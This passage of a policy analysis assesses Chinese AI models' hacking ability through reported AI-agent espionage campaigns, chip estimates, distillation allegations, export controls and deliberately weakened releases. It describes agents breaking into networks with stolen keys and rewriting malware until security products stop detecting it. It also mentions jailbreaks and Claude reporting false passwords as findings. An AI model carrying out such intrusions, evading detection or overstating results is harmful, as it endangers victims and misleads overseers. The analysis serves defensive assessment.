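Other sceptics accept the facts but question how much they matter. Woodward and Rogoyski cite independent analysts who stressed that the tools were unsophisticated and that the new element was coordinating them at high volume. They add that the AI campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Anthropic's own account largely supports this. The hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery.

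Anthropic's September 2026 report partly addresses the complaint about evidence, because it includes technical indicators for several later groups that other companies can compare with their own records. It calls GTG-1002 only a "suspected" state-sponsored campaign, which is weaker than the high confidence Anthropic expressed in 2025, although that may just be loose wording. The best support for the original account came from CrowdStrike, which in October 2026 described a similar division of labour between people and AI in a campaign that used a different model. This makes Anthropic's description of the method more credible, but not its attribution to China.

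### Vapor Panda and DeepSeek

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked group ran ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The attacks began on 17 October. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group used a single control server to target more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, American defence and semiconductor companies, and telecoms providers.

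Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that the hackers' server intermittently exposed their tools, target files and transcripts. CrowdStrike presumably learned from these that DeepSeek was the main model, but it could not identify the second one.

In the transcripts, an operator gave the agents instructions in Chinese at decision points, such as to find Windows machines without CrowdStrike's security software. The agents chose the individual commands and tried another route when one failed. At a pharmaceutical company, an agent combined an unsigned login message with a flaw in how the software read documents to reach a service that holds cloud credentials. It then worked its way up to an administrator's account.

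In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the organisation's mail directory, which contained authentication keys that had probably never been changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's pass and read mailboxes. It then entered the internal network using network settings from one user's sent mail and a key that the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

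These cases show that hackers can use DeepSeek for long attacks on real networks, but they don't establish the model's success rate. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, less than 5 per cent of the targets, but judged that about 140, or 70 per cent, were definitely compromised or showed signs of it. Even an exact count would measure the whole operation, including the operator's choice of targets, the stolen keys and the second model, not just DeepSeek. Bot Mutiny adds that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it drew on cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

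In a single intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens, roughly 14 times what UK AISI allows for an attempt on "The Last Ones". At the rates implied by UK AISI's cost estimates, that much text would cost about $17 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $1,200 with Opus 4.6. The comparison is crude because the published accounts do not give the DeepSeek version or the mix of new and repeated text. Still, real attackers can afford to let a cheap model work for much longer than government testers do.

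The attacks also fit DeepSeek's test results, which were good on web flaws and poor on building exploits. The two intrusions described in most detail relied on web flaws and stolen credentials.

### Reports from Microsoft, Google and the FBI

ARTEX spread quickly among other groups. In November 2026 Microsoft named six that had used it, including the Chinese groups Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon and the North Korean groups Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). Another Chinese group, Storm-0940, made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft 365 accounts in one attack, and went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft found no new techniques in ARTEX. Microsoft's findings are good evidence that state hackers are adopting AI agents, but the press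 accounts do not name the models, so analysts can learn little from them about any country's AI.

In an alert on 13 November, the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the ARTEX systems it analysed, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were reasonably capable, cheap, and showed no visible guardrails when a user described the work as penetration testing. The FBI's analysis is better evidence of hackers' preferences than any single campaign, but it covers only people who chose ARTEX. The sample may also favour careless operators. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the public internet, and a disciplined intelligence unit would probably not leave one exposed.

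Google's threat researchers had seen several groups use ARTEX since late August, including criminals who extort money. iTnews reports that one of the researchers, Rohit Nambiar, described the Vapor Panda campaign as a warning shot from unsophisticated hackers and saw no evidence yet of attacks without a person in charge. His description of the hackers as unsophisticated fits poorly with CrowdStrike's view that the group is linked to a state, although people who work for a state can be unskilled too. CrowdStrike judged that an earlier ARTEX campaign against South Korean financial institutions was probably the work of an individual in China. According to the FBI, the hackers in that case stole personal information on about 67,000 people.

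Anthropic's September report adds two cases with American models:

- GTG-20006, which Anthropic's evidence links to the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents automatically rewrote it until the product no longer did.
- GTG-10007, a group of Chinese speakers probably based in Changsha, used Claude to search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Two of the operators were undergraduates.

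The second case is hard to classify. Anthropic calls it espionage, and the group scouted foreign government networks, but it concentrated its hands-on attacks on victims inside China. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that a state agency directed the group.

### What an attack reveals about a model

A successful attack shows that a model was good enough for the job, but the hackers may have had a better one available. They also consider price, reliability and whether the model will refuse. In all of Anthropic's hacking cases from December 2025 to August 2026, the attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no such misuse of the more powerful Fable or Mythos. One criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. Similarly, DeepSeek's Flash models are popular but not necessarily the best Chinese models for hacking.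 In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 was better at attacking compiled programs.

The GTG-1002 hackers may have picked Claude for its ability, since CAISI's tests in September 2025 found DeepSeek's models well behind American ones at hacking. But they may simply have found it convenient, because Claude Code was a ready-made agent that could use tools and work for hours. Their choice therefore doesn't establish that Chinese models were not good enough in 2025.

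The use of DeepSeek a year later also has several possible explanations. Chinese models had improved, but by then anyone could also download ARTEX and connect it to almost any model, and Anthropic was banning the accounts of hackers it caught. DeepSeek was cheap and rarely refused requests. Not every Chinese-speaking group switched, since GTG-10007 was using Claude in the period covered by Anthropic's 2026 report. The most informative evidence would come from a group that had both American and Chinese models and gave them different tasks. Vapor Panda might have been such a group, but its second model is unknown.

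Governments can learn even less from a lack of reported attacks. Ding and Anderson note that hackers like open-weight models because they can run them locally and change their settings. When they run a model locally, no provider has a log of its use. Hackers who use a Chinese company's own service may leave logs there, but Lee points out that Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their models.

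How much a lack of public reports should lower an estimate depends on how likely outsiders are to detect and report use. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a state unit is using a certain model. If outsiders would detect and report such use within a year 80 per cent of the time, a year without a report should lower that estimate to about 17 per cent. If they would do so only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 47 per cent. The second assumption is probably more accurate for an open-weight model run on private hardware.

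Counts of attacks also depend on how well investigators can detect them. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October before the month ended. Some of that increase is probably real, but investigators had also just learned to recognize ARTEX.

### What a state adds to a model

Much of what made the Greek intrusion possible came from the operator's files. Government hackers can collect stolen passwords, old directories and network keys for years before they need them. The hackers may also already be inside the target's network. CrowdStrike found that another China-linked group, Warp Panda, had entered some victims' networks as early as late 2023, according to TechRepublic's *CrowdStrike Identifies New China-Nexus Espionage Actor* (2025). A model that starts with this kind of access can skip the break-in, which is often the part of an attack that defenders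 are best prepared for.

States also supply infrastructure. In August 2026 the US Justice Department seized the domains of QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a relay that disguised where traffic came from. Lee writes that a Chinese contractor had run them since 2018 for clients that included the Ministry of State Security and the army. Human engineers built this system before AI agents could do such work. An agent connected to it would have a large list of possible targets and hidden routes to reach them, neither of which comes with a downloaded model.

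Unpublished vulnerabilities are another advantage. An intelligence service with a stock of working exploits can give one to a model that could not have built it, and let the model do the routine work afterwards. The GTG-10007 case suggests that models can also help build such a stock. The group's research with Claude produced working exploits for several families of network and security equipment, and the group used a separate workflow to try to exploit the same equipment at government organisations around the world. The research found a dozen or more possible flaws in one month, though some may have proved worthless.

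For these reasons, a state's hackers can be more capable than the country's own AI models, even without foreign models like those GTG-20006 used.

State hackers may also make less use of AI than their country's best models would allow. A strong model does not help a unit that cannot write a good harness or catch the model's false claims. A company's best unreleased model may never reach the state's hackers. Some units will also avoid AI agents because they are easy to detect. The NCSC warned on 24 November that these tools "trade stealth for speed", although future versions may be harder to detect. An espionage group that wants to read a ministry's mail for years has good reason to rely on careful human operators instead.

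Analysts can separate the model's contribution from the state's by comparing the same group before and after it adopts AI. Vapor Panda has operated since 2021. KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026) reports that the group probably adopted ARTEX to gain more access in less time, with no change of mission. The Taiwanese company TeamT5 saw state-affiliated Chinese groups more than double their volume of attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models. Both comparisons suggest that AI has so far mainly let existing groups attack more targets. They do not show how much additional useful intelligence the groups obtained, which would matter most to the governments they spied on.

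## Chips, training methods and copied model outputs

Outsiders can test a model only after its release, and investigators see only the models that hackers have used. To judge what a company has in-house or could build next year, analysts therefore look at what goes into a model. They usually estimate how much computing power the developer has, then consider what models trained with similar amounts could do. Estimates of Chinese developers' computing power are very uncertain, and GLM-5.3 shows that even a correct estimate can lead to the wrong conclusion about a model's capability.

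### Counting China's chips

Analysts compare different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, with one unit equal to the rated speed of an Nvidia H100 on 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and production data to estimate that about 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips China makes itself, and 72 per cent in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei overtook Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports to the country paused. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

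Smuggling is the least certain part of the count, and most of the evidence on it exists because American export controls made the trade illegal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its researchers used two methods. They added up the chips that indictments and journalists describe as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. Separately, they estimated the size of the grey market inside China from the number of vendors and their sales. The medians, 530,000 and 700,000 respectively, are reassuringly close, but both depend on guesses about what stays hidden. For the first, the researchers assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of diversion comes to light.

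The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 make up more than a third of the diverted total, though nobody has shown that they are in China.

Epoch's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, within a range of 1.5 to 2.8 million depending on how many chips were smuggled in. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* instead divides demand for compute by the share of installed chips in use at any given moment. The analyst assumes a share of 20 per cent, within a range of 10 to 30, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents. The central estimate is therefore around 3.7 million, roughly double Epoch's, though the two may refer to different dates. If only 10 per cent of chips are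 in use, the same demand implies more than 7 million.

Other sources are less independent than they look. The Federal Reserve (2026) also used Epoch's data in its comparison of national computing capacity. It warned that its Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems.

Large data centres are easier to check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 per cent of the largest American data centre's. Satellite images can't show who uses the chips, though. Chinese companies can also legally rent computing power abroad, which wouldn't appear in customs records or in images of data centres in China.

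### From chips to a model

Some developers disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their resources. Epoch AI used the published accounts of the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax to work out what they spend on computing. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the two combined.

Technical disclosures allow a more direct estimate for a single model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations for every active parameter (one the model uses to process a given token) and every token of training data. In February 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and learned from 28.5 trillion tokens, according to an announcement on Business Wire. So:

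training compute ≈ 6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^24 operations

Epoch estimates that DeepSeek R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations to train and, much more speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10^25. If the o1 estimate is right, GLM-5 needed about a sixth as much compute as o1, which dates from 2024. GLM-5.2, which is almost exactly the same size as GLM-5 and probably has the same base model, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 on short hacking tasks. An analyst who assumed that equal compute means equal ability would have expected GLM-5 to be weaker than o1.

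The reasoning fails because developers get more ability from the same amount of compute every year as they improve their data and methods. Analysts can partly correct for this by comparing a model only with recent ones. They should also give less weight to the final training run. Epoch found that Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so a developer's total computing budget is probably a better guide to how fast it can improve.

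### What a compute estimate would have missed

GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a huge body of text. An analyst who was waiting for a larger base model would have forecast no change, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled. The Japanese test found a similar jump, so the gain is real, although only Z.ai vouches for the cause. (Outsiders could check part of the claim by comparing the two sets of published weights, which should be very similar if the base is the same.)

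eWeek reports that Z.ai credited expanded reinforcement learning and synthetic training environments. In reinforcement learning the model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. Z.ai's technical report *GLM-5* (2026) describes three rounds of it, on reasoning, then on tasks with tools, then on general use. Exploits suit this method well. Because software can check them automatically, the model can learn from its own attempts without a human expert or a stronger model to copy.

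Z.ai wrote that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected", even though the company had chosen the training tasks. Outsiders counting its chips therefore had little chance of predicting the result.

It is less clear how badly this damages the method. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, and Z.ai's model card doesn't say how much. If Z.ai used a lot, analysts could correct their estimates by counting the computing power used for post-training as well as for the base model. If the gain came mostly from better training tasks, counting chips would not have revealed it, and analysts would do better to follow hiring, research papers and purchases of training data. I suspect both contributed, but no public evidence shows how much each did.

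### The allegations of copying

Chinese developers may also have gained from distilling American models. In its basic form, distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of tasks. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes other uses, such as having the stronger model filter training data or grade the weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Much of this is ordinary practice. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that distillation is now a common way of making training data, and *GLM-5* describes Z.ai distilling from its own earlier training stages. A mention of distillation in a Chinese technical paper is therefore not evidence that the developer copied from an American model.

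Chinese companies are accused of distilling American models without permission and on a very large scale. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, partly through networks of fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. CNAS reports that Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates the exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is far more than the roughly 4 billion tokens that Epoch notes can be enough to distil DeepSeek R1 into a smaller model.

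The US government has made the same accusation. A White House memo of April 2026 alleged "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mostly in China, according to PBS News' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). In July, according to a House Homeland Security Committee statement, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot "may have" run a covert platform for distillation and had trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. The Decoder identifies the model allegedly copied as Anthropic's Fable and the hardware as Nvidia's GB300.

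In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month joint investigation. The committees found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply training data. The select committee had gone further in April, arguing that China "could not field a competitive AI industry" without Western chips, equipment and stolen model capabilities.

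Outsiders can check little of the evidence against the developers, because it consists mostly of totals that the American companies calculated from their own logs, and part of the joint report is a classified annex. According to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patent applications, which anyone can read, and found that several institutions linked to the military had trained systems on American models' outputs. But those documents concern defence research projects and don't show how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

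The accused companies have said little in public. The Decoder's account of the charge against Moonshot contains no reply from the company. DeepSeek did answer an earlier accusation about OpenAI's models, writing in its 2025 *Nature* article on R1 that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. That does not address the later allegation about Claude. On smuggled chips, Huot-Marchand (2025) reported in *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying* that Nvidia answered a 2025 House report by saying it follows the US government's directions "to the letter".

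### How much copying could explain

Even if every allegation is true, that would not show that Chinese progress depends on copying. Epoch's best guess is that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage in computing power several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it, though the evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, against 72 for R1, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34. So a lot of ability transfers, but less to smaller models. Epoch also thinks that a developer needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get good reasoning across many kinds of task.

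CNAS takes the threat more seriously and argues that well-run companies would not go to such trouble if copying didn't help. It concedes that nobody can measure the gain from outside. A proper experiment would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

A less direct way to test the claim is to compare how well a developer's model writes ordinary programs and how well it writes exploits. American companies block many requests for advanced hacking help, so their public models produce far fewer good exploits than good computer programs. If a developer relied on copied outputs, its model should therefore be good at programming and bad at exploits. The gap should be smaller for a developer with good training methods of its own.

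Kimi K3 fits the first description. The Decoder argued in July that K3 might have learned mostly from Claude's general, programming and agent outputs, which would explain why it was so much weaker at exploits. Z.ai's later table allows a comparison with GLM-5.3:

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, %) | 81.0 | 88.3 | 88.2 | 88.0 |
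| DeepSWE (software engineering, %) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| ExploitBench (%) | 24.4 | 32.2 | 54.4 | 78.0 |

K3 nearly equals Fable 5 on both programming tests but has less than half its exploit score. This gap is consistent with The Decoder's explanation, but also with Moonshot simply putting its limited computing power into skills that customers pay for. CNAS warns that both explanations would produce the same pattern of scores. The pattern is also not unique to Chinese models. Anthropic's Opus 4.8, tested with its filters off, scored only 38 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's July test.

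GLM-5.3 is more informative because it is no better than K3 at programming in these tests but scores 22 points higher on exploits. Z.ai's training must therefore have taught it something beyond general programming skill. It is unlikely to have learned this from copied exploits, because American companies restrict those outputs most. Reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks is a more plausible explanation, and it is the one Z.ai gives.

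This doesn't clear Z.ai of copying, although it was not among the three companies Anthropic named. According to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*, the White House alleged in its memo that the campaigns used jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's refusals. Some exploit material could have leaked out that way. Copied programming answers could also have made the model good enough to start learning exploits by itself. In that case, tighter restrictions would still slow Chinese developers, but with a delay and by slowing their general progress. GLM-5.3 makes it hard to believe that blocking hacking answers alone will keep Chinese models bad at hacking.

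A better test would compare how Chinese models perform on hacking tasks that American services refuse and on equally difficult tasks that those services allow. If models from several Chinese developers lagged further behind American models on the refused tasks, the case that they depend on copied outputs would be much stronger. Government institutes already have most of the models and tasks they would need.

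### Training a model and running it in attacks

Chip shortages limit the training of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. For a model of GLM-5's size, one attempt at UK AISI's range "The Last Ones", limited to 100 million tokens, would take at most about 8 × 10^18 operations. The computation used to train the base model would be enough for about 850,000 such attempts. The real number is probably higher, because software can store and reuse results for text the model has already read.

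In the Vapor Panda campaign, the planning agents used far more text, about 1.4 billion tokens in one intrusion. Even if all of the roughly 200 targets had needed that much, the campaign would have taken only about 0.3 per cent of the computing power used to train a model like GLM-5.

Memory is a more practical obstacle for a small group of hackers. GLM-5's parameters take up about 744 gigabytes in 8-bit form, and an H100 chip holds 80, so they need at least ten chips to run one copy. But they can rent the chips or pay a hosting company by the token.

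Chinese chips are also better suited to running models than to training them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* explains that the speed of answering users often depends on how fast a chip moves data through its memory, where Huawei is more competitive, while training depends on raw calculation, where Nvidia's advantage is greatest. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. H100-equivalents measure only calculation, so counting chips this way can understate how many copies of a model China could run.

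Running costs matter to companies with millions of customers. eWeek quotes an analyst who expects the growing use of AI agents to increase Z.ai's losses. Running costs would matter less to a state attacking on a very large scale. A million full-length attempts on "The Last Ones" would take about 8 × 10^24 operations, which Huawei's data centre at Horinger could in principle supply in three days with its chips running at a fifth of their rated speed.

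## What developers and governments announce, withhold and regulate

A company's behaviour can offer hints about models that outsiders cannot test. Its claims alone are weak evidence, because a company with a mediocre model can make the same claims as one with an excellent model. The security company 360, for example, gave up nothing by describing its Tulongfeng tool as China's Mythos. Delaying a release is stronger evidence, because the company may lose customers and attention to its rivals while it waits. Governments likewise give up more when they restrict their own industry's exports than when they criticise another country.

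A company that keeps a model closed at its own expense has a reason, but analysts can't identify the reason from that decision alone. The model may be dangerous, the company may want to sell access, or it may be responding to a regulation that has little to do with hacking. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, UK AISI tested the model and confirmed that it was unusually capable. No foreign institute has reported that kind of access to a withheld Chinese model, so analysts must rely on indirect evidence.

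### Z.ai's two-week delay

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026. Axios reported that the company planned to give selected security partners access in controlled environments during that time. Ding and Anderson write that Z.ai also carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems.

Z.ai mentioned only safety and security when it announced the delay, and the simplest explanation is that it thought the model was dangerous. The company admitted that it could not control how people would modify or use the weights once they were public, so it had to do any safety work first. But a warning that a model is very good at hacking is also an advertisement for it, and on the same day Z.ai opened its public register of vulnerabilities and offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. It may also have wanted to reassure Chinese regulators. ChinaTalk's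 *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July Reuters report that they were considering limits on overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models.

A two-week delay is a small sacrifice, and stronger safeguards would have added little protection. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China put the cost of stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The warnings to organisations were probably more useful, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whatever people do to the model. Still, some of the flaws Z.ai reported were in the Linux kernel and widely used VMware and Apache software, and many users take longer than two weeks to install a fix.

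Later tests confirmed that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at building exploits, so an analyst who took the delay as a sign of strong hacking ability would have been right. But Z.ai had published high hacking scores along with the announcement, so the delay added little evidence. The delay would have been more informative if Z.ai had published no hacking scores, as was the case at first with GLM-5.2.

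### China's draft export ban

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them concerning AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. Ding and Anderson describe part of the proposal as a ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. The Commerce Ministry gives a more specific description in an explanation reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The ministry would ban exports of "AI-driven malicious-code generation and mutation technology", because attackers could use it against critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. Exports of technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would need a licence. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban also covers techniques for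 evading detection, and applies only to technology that meets specified thresholds.

The banned technology resembles what the GTG-20006 hackers used when their agents rewrote malware until a security product no longer detected it. The flaw-finding and exploit-building skills that foreign institutes test seem closer to the licensed technology. It is unclear how officials would classify a general-purpose model that can do both. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) advises companies to consider a product's technical measurements, actual functions and intended use, but these criteria are very open to dispute.

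Large general-purpose models have their own entry. It covers models that took at least 10^26 operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters, or rank in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or number of users. The ministry would treat a covered model differently depending on how a company takes it abroad:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | No export control |
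| Publishes the weights | Licence, normally automatic |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | No export control |

A company could therefore still publish a strong model's weights, at least under this entry, but the rule would encourage closed releases because selling access would be simpler.

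The comment period ended on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the rules as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect on 16 October and requires companies to register certain exports of the listed technologies in advance, including licences for use abroad. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may mean open-weight releases.

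The ministry says it aims to keep dangerous technology away from non-state actors and malicious entities. Some outside analysts see commercial or strategic motives. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times (*China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026) that the list targets industries in which China has a growing advantage. Charles Li of TeamT5 told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly regards its models' cyber capabilities as strategic assets. The commercial explanation fits the entries on solar panels and gene therapy well but the ban on malware technology poorly, since China would hardly expect to earn much from selling malware generators.

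None of these explanations implies that a Chinese company already has the kind of tool the ban describes. The ministry clearly regulates in advance, because ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the 10^26 threshold and that the largest had used about a fifth as much compute. The threshold matches one in a 2023 American executive order, and Chinese officials could likewise have based the malware entry on foreign examples. The proposal also restricts only exports, so Chinese agencies could keep using anything on the list.

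ChinaTalk notes that companies have an incentive to release large models before the rules become final, because the controls do not cover technology that is already public. Foreign analysts could therefore misread a burst of open releases in late 2026 as evidence that Beijing is relaxed about them or that they will continue at the same rate.

### Alibaba's closed flagship and Plattner's warning

In spring 2026, Claudia Plattner, the president of Germany's BSI, reportedly told a closed meeting of the Bundestag's digital committee that several Chinese companies had stopped updating their open models, which could mean they were continuing their work in private. She also thought companies such as Alibaba might be close to Mythos-like hacking abilities. Alibaba did later withhold the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model. The Bulgarian site Investor.bg takes its account of her remarks from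 a Politico story based on three anonymous legislators, so her exact words are uncertain.

A lack of updates is weak evidence, because a company may not have finished its next model or may have moved its engineers to another product. Later events support Plattner only in part. Moonshot and Z.ai both launched strong open-weight models in the summer, so Chinese developers had not closed their models in general. She was right that Chinese developers were close, but the evidence came from a different company's open release. That model, GLM-5.3, came close to Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and its weights were public within about four months of her warning.

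Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, but Plattner also noted that Chinese companies might not give trusted partners such access, a problem that remains unsolved. European agencies were already relying on Britain and the United States for information about Mythos, and if a Chinese model were closed, they might have no ally with access to it.

Alibaba's decision has at least three possible explanations:

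- **Danger.** The model may be too good at hacking to release. However, Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba's recent models have reduced offensive abilities, which makes this a weaker reason to withhold the weights.
- **Money.** Customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it. The House report describes leading Chinese developers as running heavy losses and beginning to charge more for what they used to give away.
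- **Regulation.** Qwen3.8-Max already has more than two trillion parameters, and in September Alibaba announced plans for models with five to ten trillion. A new flagship could easily fall under the proposed controls, which exempt paid access.

The commercial explanation is sufficient without assuming a secret hacking capability. Regulation may have contributed, but it cannot have caused the pauses Plattner described, which came months before the proposal. Analysts should therefore raise their estimate of Alibaba's hacking capability only slightly, if at all, but they should be less certain of it because they can no longer run the full model privately.

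### Models weakened before release

Tencent and Moonshot weakened Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before release, possibly because they were worried about misuse. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said in November that models' cyber ability "will reach a threshold where it's actually possible to do harm". The companies may also have wanted to comply early with the proposed export rules, or to avoid alarming foreign customers, few of whom need a model that writes exploits.

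The timing does not show whether the proposal influenced Hy4, which Tencent released within weeks of it. If Tencent left hacking material out of the model's main training data, it must have decided to do so much earlier. But the ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the proposal, so Tencent could have known what was coming. Tencent could also have trained the finished model to refuse hacking requests, which takes far less time.

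Ding and Anderson do not explain which methods the two companies used. The method matters because a model that only refuses still has the skill, which anyone with the weights can bring out, so a model that never learned it is safer. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, said that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method eliminates the risk. Z.ai's experience with GLM-5.3 also suggests that further training can add a lot of hacking skill to an existing base model. Testers could check whether a weakened model still has the skill by briefly retraining a copy on hacking tasks. If its scores recovered almost immediately, the model probably had the skill before the retraining.

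Foreign governments could once treat a Chinese company's best downloadable model as a rough guide to the best model it had. They can't do so if the company deliberately weakens the models it releases. Suppose Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 in-house and released a version without the exploit training. Foreign testers might have measured a score near GLM-5.2's 24 per cent on ExploitBench and concluded that Z.ai had made no progress, when it had a model that scored more than twice as high.

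Estimates of the lag would go wrong in the same way. If a country's released models stayed at the same level of hacking ability, their measured lag would grow by a month every month, no matter how fast the developers improved their internal models.

The weakened model is still the right one to test when estimating what criminals can download, including what attackers can get from it by retraining. To estimate what the developer could supply to its own government, analysts can look at skills the developer had no reason to weaken. If K3.1 Pro were much better than K3 at programming but worse at exploits, deliberate weakening would be a likely cause.

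Copying from American models can leave the same pattern, so analysts who look for it as a sign of copying should use models from before the companies began weakening their releases.

### Military customers and research links

A strong internal model matters more to foreign governments if its developer works with the armed forces. Analysts look for such links in procurement notices, research papers and company records. The House joint report has an annex on Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) and the Cyberspace Force of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Zhipu is already on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations.

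A procurement notice shows what a military unit wanted to buy and when. If the unit also publishes the winning bid, analysts can identify the supplier. Neither document shows that the product worked. The AI's intended task also matters, because armies buy AI to summarise documents and answer routine questions too. Research papers can give more technical detail, but they usually describe experiments, and a unit may never use the result.

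Because GLM-5.3's weights are public, a PLA unit can download the model without a contract and without telling Zhipu. A lack of contracts therefore does not show that the PLA isn't using GLM, and military use of GLM does not prove that Zhipu cooperated. A contract would be most significant if it gave the PLA unreleased models or help from Zhipu's engineers, which the PLA could not get by downloading the weights.

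The two committee chairmen behind the report, both Republicans, are also promoting a policy. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. Their investigation obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. Those companies can explain how Americans use Chinese models but are unlikely to know much about the PLA. The committees also used classified briefings and public research, of which outsiders can check only the research.

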